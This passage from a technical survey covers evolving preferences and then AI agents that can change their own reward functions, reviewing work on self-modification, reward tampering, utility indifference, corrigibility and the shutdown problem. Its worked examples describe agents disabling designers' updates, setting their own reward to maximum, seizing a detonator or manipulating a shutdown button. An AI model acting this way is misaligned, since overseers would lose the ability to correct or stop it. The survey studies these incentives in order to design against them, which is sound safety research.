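Even with a common scale and agreed weights, a combined reward function may have to change over time. Pitis gives the example of someone who values both work and play. A step of work earns 0.3 and a step of play earns 0.5. The discount factor is 0.9 for work, whose benefits last, and 0.5 for play. With equal weights, the plans have these values:

| Plan | Combined value |
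|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. If the person adds up the values again tomorrow with equal weights, the best plan will be to play that day and work from the next. If they put off work like this at every step, they end up with the worst plan in the table.

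Pitis proves that no fixed set of weights can avoid this kind of problem in general. The proof assumes the conditions of Harsanyi's theorem and dynamically consistent combined preferences, and it allows the objectives to have any discount factors. If two plans for tomorrow are equally good for work but differ in play, the difference in their value must be multiplied by 0.5 when they are evaluated today, since only play is at stake. If they differ only in work, the difference must be multiplied by 0.9, so no single combined discount factor fits both cases. Fixed weights are enough when all the objectives have the same discount factor.

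The solution is to multiply each objective's weight by its own discount factor after every step. If the weights start out equal, work counts 1.8 times as much as play after one step and (0.9/0.5)⁵ ≈ 19 times as much after five. If the weights are rescaled to keep work's at 1, a step of work always earns 0.3, while a step of play earns 0.5 at first, 0.28 after one step and 0.03 after five. The combined reward for play falls even though neither objective's own reward function changes, so the person plays once and works from then on, as planned.

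State augmentation handles the changing weights by adding only one number to the state for each objective. It is harder to decide whether the person should keep following weights set long ago. Someone who started the same plan today would give work and play equal weight again, so following the old weights in effect lets the earliest self decide for all the later ones.

As a compromise, Pitis suggests "historical discounting", which moves the inherited weights part of the way back towards the current ones at each step. A parameter η, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the inherited weights to keep. In Pitis's example, the person's preference changes over ten steps from constant play to one break every ten steps.

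| η | Best plan | Value to the first self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | play for 5 steps, then once every 10 | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | play for 3 steps, then once every 10 | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | play once, work for 14 steps, then play once every 10 | 3.105 |
| 1 | play once, then always work | 3.200 |

With η at 0.9, the first self loses only 3% of the value of its ideal plan, and the later selves eventually get their breaks. The compromise works well here because the first self heavily discounts distant steps. If it cared as much about the distant future as about the present, as someone with strong political or religious convictions might, it would lose much more.

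### People who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) uses an example to show what happens when people's probabilities differ. Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

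If the robot splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get a utility of 20. If instead it gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, because each is 90% sure of getting the whole cake, which is worth 30. Both prefer this policy in advance, although it is a bet on the colour. Critch and Russell prove that no fixed weights on Alice's and Bob's utilities would lead the robot to follow it.

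The robot needs weights that change with what it observes. Before each decision, it multiplies each person's starting weight by the probability that person originally assigned to everything the robot has observed so far. If the weights start out equal and the cake is red, the ratio becomes 0.9 to 0.1 in Alice's favour. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 for splitting it. Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto optimal by the two people's own beliefs exactly when it follows this rule for some starting weights. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, the ratio would never change and Harsanyi's sum with fixed weights would be correct.

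This is another case in which priorities change although nobody's wants do. It is less clear that the result is desirable, because the bet produces a total utility of 30 whatever colour the cake turns out to be, while splitting the cake would produce 40. Alice and Bob both expect to gain from the bet only because their beliefs conflict. A robot that used one set of probabilities for both of them, as Pettigrew's rule does for a person's selves, would split the cake if their weights were equal. Critch and Russell also assume that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and they acknowledge that the arrangement works only if the loser remains willing to honour it.

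### Groups whose preferences evolve

A group's decisions may also change what its members want. David Parkes and Ariel Procaccia model this in *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences* (2013). In their social choice MDP, each state lists every member's current ranking of the options, and each action selects one option. The choice can affect how members rank the options next time. A policy is a voting rule because it specifies which option to select for each list of rankings.

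The policy with the highest total reward can begin with an option that everyone ranks last. Suppose an organisation with two members, Ann and Ben, picks one campaign a month. Ann ranks the campaigns A, B, C and Ben ranks them B, A, C. A campaign earns 2 points from each member who ranks it first, 1 from each who ranks it second and 0 from each who ranks it last. Running A or B earns 3 points and doesn't change the rankings. Running C earns nothing but leads both members to rank A first, so A then earns 4 points a month. Running C once and then A for four months earns 16 points, compared with 15 for running A or B for all five months, and starting with C also earns more over any longer period.

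This resembles the influence incentive in Bob's case, except that the system gains by producing agreement. Sometimes a group needs agreement, as when a shared failure ends a pointless argument. But the points are the same whether agreement comes from experience or manipulation. Parkes and Procaccia study how to find the best policy subject to conditions from voting theory. A condition excluding any option that every member ranks below some other option would rule out C, but the disagreement would last.

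The number of states grows quickly. Three options can be ranked in six ways, so ten members can have 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, lists of rankings. Parkes and Procaccia use symmetries to make such problems manageable. For example, if the members are interchangeable, the model needs to record only how many hold each ranking, which reduces the 60 million lists to 3,003 states.

### Pairwise preferences without a common scale

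The campaign example turns rankings into points, which again assumes that one member's points are worth as much as another's. A more recent model can do without this assumption. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, define a Markov decision contest, which is like an MDP except that it replaces the reward function with a preference margin

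M((s, a), (s′, a′)).

The margin M is positive if taking action a in state s is preferable to taking a′ in s′, and swapping the two reverses its sign. For a group, M can be the fraction of members who prefer the first minus the fraction who prefer the second. Each member then has to compare only their own options, as in ParetoUD.

To compare two policies, one runs each for a long time, draws a step at random from each run, and takes the average margin between the two steps. A policy is optimal if its average margin against every other policy is at least zero. Such a policy can exist even when the group's preferences form a cycle. Suppose three members rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB. Two members prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Every option loses to some other, but a policy that spends a third of its time on each never loses on average. No ordinary reward function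 can represent these preferences, because it would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A.

Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that some optimal policy depends only on the current state, though it may have to choose actions at random. They also show how to find one in polynomial time. Both results assume that no fixed policy can get trapped in different parts of the environment depending on where it starts. Their method uses how often the agent takes each action in each state to reduce the problem to a linear program. With 100 states and 4 actions, this program has 501 variables and 901 constraints, whereas treating the problem as a game between all the deterministic policies would involve about 10⁶⁰ policies. The result is surprising because a contest is more general than an MDP, yet both belong to the same complexity class.

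Hedged Policy Iteration is an algorithm proposed for larger problems. In each round, it estimates how each action would compare in the long run with the current policy's typical behaviour, and makes the better actions more likely. After K rounds, the average of its policies is within order 1/√K of optimal, so halving the error takes about four times as many rounds.

The experiments compared a deep-learning version of the algorithm with an earlier method, Self-Play Preference Optimization, on 13 simulated control tasks that mostly ran for up to 2,048 steps. Colaço Carr and colleagues conclude that their algorithm learns significantly faster. The task-by-task evidence for this is weaker, because they report that its confidence interval was above or overlapped with the earlier method's on 12 of the 13 tasks, and an overlap doesn't show an advantage. Eleven of the tasks used ordinary rewards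 rewritten as preference margins, two used circular preferences, and none involved the preferences of real people.

Markov decision contests also don't cover preferences that evolve, since M stays fixed. A modeller could add θ to the state, but someone would still have to compare a step taken by natural Bob with one taken by influenced Bob. Letting both Bobs vote on every comparison avoids that judgement but makes every policy optimal. Natural Bob always votes for doing nothing and influenced Bob always votes for the conspiracy theories, so every margin is zero. The margin records only which action each Bob prefers, so strength of preference cannot break the tie.

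## Agents whose own reward function can be changed

So far, the changing reward function has belonged to a person or a group. An AI agent also has a reward function, usually stored as code or data. The agent may find a way to rewrite it, and its designers may want to replace it when they discover a mistake. Whether the agent has a reason to seek or resist such a change depends on which reward function it uses to judge the future and on how it expects to act after the change.

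### Three ways to value a rewrite

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, model an agent whose every action has two parts. One part affects the world, and the other selects the reward function the agent will have at the next step. (They call it a utility function.) The agent can always keep the function it has. They compare three ways of valuing a plan:

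- A hedonistic agent scores each step with the reward function it will have after that step.
- An ignorant agent scores every step with its present reward function, and assumes it will go on following its present policy even after a rewrite.
- A realistic agent also scores every step with its present reward function, but predicts that after a rewrite it will do whatever the new function favours.

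In symbols, the realistic agent at time t maximises

E [ Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ R_θₜ(sₖ, aₖ, sₖ₊₁) ], with k running from t onwards,

where its later reward functions determine the later actions. The ignorant agent maximises the same sum but takes the later actions from its present policy. The hedonistic agent uses R_θₖ₊₁ in place of R_θₜ.

Suppose an agent's present reward function pays 1 for each step of useful work and nothing for idleness. Before the first of five steps, the agent can install a replacement that pays 10 for each step of doing nothing and nothing for work. Without discounting, the three agents value the choice as follows:

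| Agent | Keep the function | Install the replacement | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 50 | install |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | either |
| Realistic | 5 | 0 | keep |

Any agent that installs the replacement will stop working, so the ignorant agent is wrong to expect the second 5. The ignorant agent resembles the naive planner, who expects to carry out a plan that she will abandon, while the realistic agent resembles the sophisticated planner. The hedonistic agent has the same kind of incentive as a system that converts Bob under the real-time objective, except that it converts itself.

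Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove a theorem about each agent. They limit rewards to between 0 and 1, so a hedonistic agent can do no better than to install a function that always returns 1. Their example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its reward to 1. The program then has no reason to play well. In the worst case, its only remaining goals are to survive and to stop anyone from restoring the old function. The ignorant agent assigns a plan the same value whether or not it includes a rewrite, so it may ruin itself by accident.

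The theorem about realistic agents is more encouraging. It assumes that the agent starts with the best policy by its own standard, and that neither the environment nor the rewards respond directly to a rewrite. Every policy the agent later installs will then choose the best actions by its original reward function in every situation the agent reaches. This is because every observation in the model has some chance of occurring, so a new policy that acted badly after one of them would lower the expected total reward, and the agent would do better to keep the old policy. The theorem covers agents that break ties in any way, whereas Hibbard's earlier result, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), covered only agents that rewrite themselves when they expect a strict gain.

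The theorem doesn't rule out the chess program tampering with the game software so that it reports false wins. Nor does it help if the original reward function is wrong. A realistic agent has the same reason to reject its designers' correction as to reject the reward for idleness, since by its present function both lead to worse behaviour. Such an agent may turn itself into one that doesn't learn if its reward function is supposed to improve through learning. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a related danger in agents that edit their own learning methods, where an edit that improves performance now can leave the agent unable to learn properly from later corrections.

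### Planning with or without the change

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) develops current-reward-function optimisation, in which an agent judges the future by its present reward function. A standard reinforcement learning agent maximises Σ R(sₜ; θₜ), so it may gain by changing θₜ. At time k, a current-reward-function agent instead maximises Σ R(sₜ; θₖ) over the later steps. Since θₖ is already fixed, the agent can't raise its score by installing a function that gives higher rewards. It may still care about future reward functions because they determine its later actions.

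An agent may take into account how a change to its reward function will affect its later actions, or it may ignore this effect. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call these two kinds of agent TI-considering and TI-ignoring, where TI stands for time inconsistency. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends sorting mail. After the first of five steps, its designers will start rewarding it for deliveries instead, which are worth 0 under its current reward function. The agent can prevent the switch by spending the first step disabling the update, but it earns nothing for that step.

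| Version | Allow the update | Disable the update |
|---|---|---|
| TI-considering | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| TI-ignoring | 1 + 4 = 5 | 0 + 4 = 4 |

The TI-considering agent disables the update because it predicts that the update would make it spend four steps on deliveries. The TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would sort mail for all five steps, so it calculates that disabling the update would waste time. It sorts mail for one step and then makes deliveries, as its designers intended.

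A drawback of the TI-ignoring agent is that it makes plans it won't carry out. Suppose it could spend the first step building a machine that doubles its later output, instead of sorting mail. It would value this at 4 × 2 = 8, compared with 5 for sorting straight away, so it would build the machine. One step later, its reward function changes and the machine is useless. The agent earns 0 points as measured by the mail-sorting function, when it could have earned 1 by sorting mail in the first step, and the machine adds nothing under the delivery function either. The agent also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues therefore treat the choice of version as a choice between guarding against accidental changes and allowing deliberate ones.

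In a grid that illustrates the difference, the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. Passing the user corrects the function, and stepping on certain tiles changes it in other ways. A standard agent makes both rocks and diamonds valuable and collects both. The TI-considering agent walks around the user and collects rocks. The TI-ignoring agent neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, so its reward function is corrected and it collects diamonds. This good outcome depends on the user being in the agent's path, because the agent would not make a detour to be corrected.

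The results for both versions require that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that it scores states of the world, not future reward functions. Otherwise, for example, an agent might change its function to convince others that it will cooperate. The TI-considering result also requires that the reward function reveals nothing about what will happen next. If it did, the agent might alter the function just to learn from the user's reaction.

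A different design lets the agent prepare for updates without giving it a reason to steer them. The agent scores its actions with the reward function that the user would have installed if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. In the grid, the harmless policy goes to the user and stays there, so the agent can work out that it should collect diamonds. This design resembles the natural shifts objective, which uses the preferences a person would have had if the agent had not acted. However, the agent may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the harmless policy.

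### Compensating the agent for a change

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) proposes a method that leaves the agent aware of a possible change to its reward function but makes it indifferent to whether the change happens. The motivating example is an AI wired to explosives, which a guard will detonate if the AI misbehaves. An AI that wants to survive has a reason to seize the detonator, so Armstrong adjusts its utility to make being blown up worth as much to it as not being blown up.

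Let X be an event that either happens or doesn't, such as the detonation. Take all the possible worlds that share one history up to X, and let E₁ be those in which X happens and E₀ those in which it doesn't. If u is the original utility and U(E) is its average over a set of worlds E, the new utility in each world ω of E₁ is

v(ω) = u(ω) − U(E₁) + U(E₀).

In E₀, v equals u. The average of v is then the same in both sets, and Armstrong proves that the agent's decisions before X don't depend on how likely X is. The method's main attraction is that designers can apply the formula without understanding what u rewards. Armstrong preferred X to be an event like a quantum measurement, whose probability the agent cannot change. A human overseer's decision to press a button is a much harder case, because the agent can influence it.

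*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) applies the method to such a button. The agent takes an action a₁, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button (o), and then takes an action a₂. It should maximise a normal utility U_N if nobody presses the button and a shutdown utility U_S if someone does. It should not try to prevent or provoke a press, and any new agents it builds should also obey shutdown commands.

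Simply switching from U_N to U_S fails unless the two are carefully balanced. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that the button will be pressed. The agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, but either change reduces the value of normal operation by 1.

| Value of shutdown | Leave the button alone | Prevent a press | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
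| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent leaves the button alone only in the middle row. A fixed value for shutdown won't stay balanced for long, because the value of normal operation changes as the agent's prospects do. Soares and colleagues therefore add a compensating term f, which depends on the first action:

U = U_N(a₁, o, a₂) if nobody presses the button,

U = U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if someone does, where

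f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

The first part of f pays the agent what it would have expected without a press, and the second part takes away what it expects to get from shutdown. Both cases then have the same expected value, so

E[U; a₁] = E[U_N | no press; a₁].

In the example, leaving the button alone is now worth 10 and each kind of interference is worth 9, whatever the value of shutdown. The agent won't give up any utility to change the chance of a press. Since f doesn't depend on a₂, the best second action after a press is the one that maximises U_S, so the agent shuts down properly.

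### What indifference fails to secure

Two serious shortcomings follow from the same equation. The value of an action depends only on what happens without a press, so the agent ignores everything that matters only during shutdown. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery. Making the machinery obey shutdown commands would lower U_N by 0.01, while omitting this feature would lower U_S by 1,000 after a press. The agent omits the feature because f rises by enough to offset the loss in U_S. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the reduction in U_N and however large the loss in U_S.

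The second problem is that the agent can benefit from pressing its own button after bad news. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, its expected utility is 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10, and the agent receives that amount as compensation after tails. The plan's expected utility is therefore 10, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin. An agent that cannot reach its own button might commit to doing something destructive after bad news, so that its programmers would press it.

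A TI-ignoring agent would have no use for the arm, because it scores tails at 0 whether or not anyone presses the button. But it wouldn't give up any reward for obedient machinery, because it plans as if its reward function will never change.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, extend compensation to a switch between any two reward functions, R and R′, at a set time. Just after the switch, the agent receives a single corrective reward,

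C = V*(R, h) − V(R′, π, h),

where h is the history so far. V*(R, h) is the most it could have expected from then on under R, and V(R′, π, h) is what it expects under R′ from its own policy π. They prove that the agent acts optimally for R before the switch and for R′ afterwards.

Their example is a robot that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at a concert and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. Without the corrective reward C, it gives everyone a wristband, because this earns about 0.99 points per guest, compared with 0.50 for an honest policy. With C, extra drink sales no longer add to its total, so it gives wristbands only to guests who look old enough. However, the agent has no reason to keep C in its own code, because it would expect to lose nothing by deleting it. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest cancelling slightly less than the whole expected reward under R′, which would give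 the agent a small incentive to keep C.

The timing of compensation also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that gives the agent the reward it would expect, but only once it has reached the button. The agent may still avoid the button or turn itself into an agent without one.

### Repairs and replacements

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes an improvement called causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent evaluates its plans as if someone outside the model had set the button, so nothing it does can affect whether the button is pressed. In a simple version, it assumes an even chance of a press whatever it does. The arm is then useless, because it doesn't change that chance. Obedient machinery is well worth having, because the agent now counts half of the 1,000-point loss. But the agent still has no reason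 to keep its overseers informed, and they can't give sensible instructions if they don't know what it is doing.

Carey and Everitt set out three conditions that together ensure the agent does no harm on average. The agent must shut down when asked. It must ensure that the human asks whenever shutting it down would be better than letting it continue. Shutting it down must also leave the human no worse off than a neutral outcome, which prevents the agent from making shutdown too harmful for the human to choose. These conditions suffice because the human stops the agent whenever continuing would be worse than shutdown, and shutdown is acceptable. The second condition is very demanding, though, because the designers need to know what counts as harm to the human and what the human will notice.

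Other proposals change how the agent weighs shutdown against its task. Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) combines compensation with a penalty term and an incentive for the agent to protect its reward function. The resulting agent meets six requirements similar to those of Soares and colleagues, but only under stated conditions, including physical safeguards. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks separate utilities in strict order, so that no gain on the task can outweigh a loss of the ability to switch the agent off. It proves that such an agent preserves its off switch in a single-step setting, and shows that accepting correction and benefiting people are logically independent, since an obedient agent can follow harmful instructions.

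Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, offers a more general construction. Hudson's MDP includes the agent's goal in the state, and each goal's best policy takes into account what the agent will do under later goals. The construction first gives the agent a free way to refuse updates, so that it never pays to block them by other means. It then replaces the goal with a short-sighted one that looks only at the current action:

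R_C(s, a) = Q(s, a with updates refused) + δ if the agent accepts updates.

Q is the value of the action under the original goal, and without the bonus δ > 0 the reward is just Q. In Hudson's example, an agent can go straight to a target, past a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, or first make a detour to a button that disables such requests. With illustrative values:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
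|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse updates | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept updates | 5 | 10 + δ |
| Disable requests first, refuse updates | 8 | 8 |
| Disable requests first, accept updates | 8 | 8 + δ |

Under the transformed goal, the agent goes straight to the target and accepts a shutdown request if one comes. Hudson proves that the construction works for any goal that doesn't directly depend on which goal the agent has, and that it doesn't reduce performance up to the first update request. An extended version penalises creating agents that would resist correction, but it requires a list of the actions that create them.

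This is the most complete of these constructions, because it applies to nearly any goal and deals with both preventing and provoking updates. But it doesn't remove the inconsistency of TI-ignoring agents. Since Q is calculated as if the agent will refuse every update, the transformed agent would still build the mail-sorting machine just before switching to deliveries. Hudson's guarantee doesn't cover this loss, because it applies only to reward up to the first request. The agent also has no strict reason to avoid an action that happens to block updates without reducing its reward.

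### Is resistance the normal case?

Elliott Thornley proved a more general theorem in 2024, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out and criticises. The theorem concerns an agent that can affect how likely its shutdown button is to be pressed. It assumes that the agent's preferences satisfy several standard conditions, such as transitivity, that the agent plans by backward induction, and that it cares about whether it has interfered with the button only because of the consequences. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

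Thorstad replies that a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, so an agent that wants to avoid disaster may now prefer to stop. Thorstad also argues that an agent that cares about people's wishes will see a difference between complying with a request and defying it, which violates the last of Thornley's conditions. Both replies assume that the agent's present reward function already gives weight to human welfare or wishes. An agent that values only rocks would learn from the request that its designers want diamonds, but would still prefer rocks. Thorstad makes a stronger case for the narrower claim that the theorem alone doesn't show that an imperfect agent would resist shutdown even to the point of causing a catastrophe.

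Thorstad also disputes a 2023 argument by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár that agents are likely to avoid shutdown in unfamiliar situations. They assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that leads to the right behaviour on the training data. If such a function favours shutdown in a new situation, swapping its reward for being shut down with its reward for a state the agent can keep returning to gives a function that opposes shutdown, as long as the discount factor γ is close enough to 1. The more such states there are, the smaller the share of functions that favour shutdown. Thorstad objects that training constrains behaviour in new situations, since a system that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. This objection undermines the assumption of equal likelihood but not the calculation about swapped rewards.

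Thornley proposes giving the agent no preference between trajectories of different lengths. The theorem then no longer implies that the agent has a reason to prevent or cause a press, because shutdown mainly changes how long the trajectory lasts. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents this way, rewarding them for choosing evenly between the available lengths and for doing as well as possible within each one. Thorstad objects that longer trajectories are often better. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short trajectory or 100 in a long one. If it chooses each length half the time, it collects 50.5 coins on average, yet it gets the maximum score for usefulness because it collects every coin available in the time it has. Hudson adds that the method does not guarantee obedience, because the agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain.
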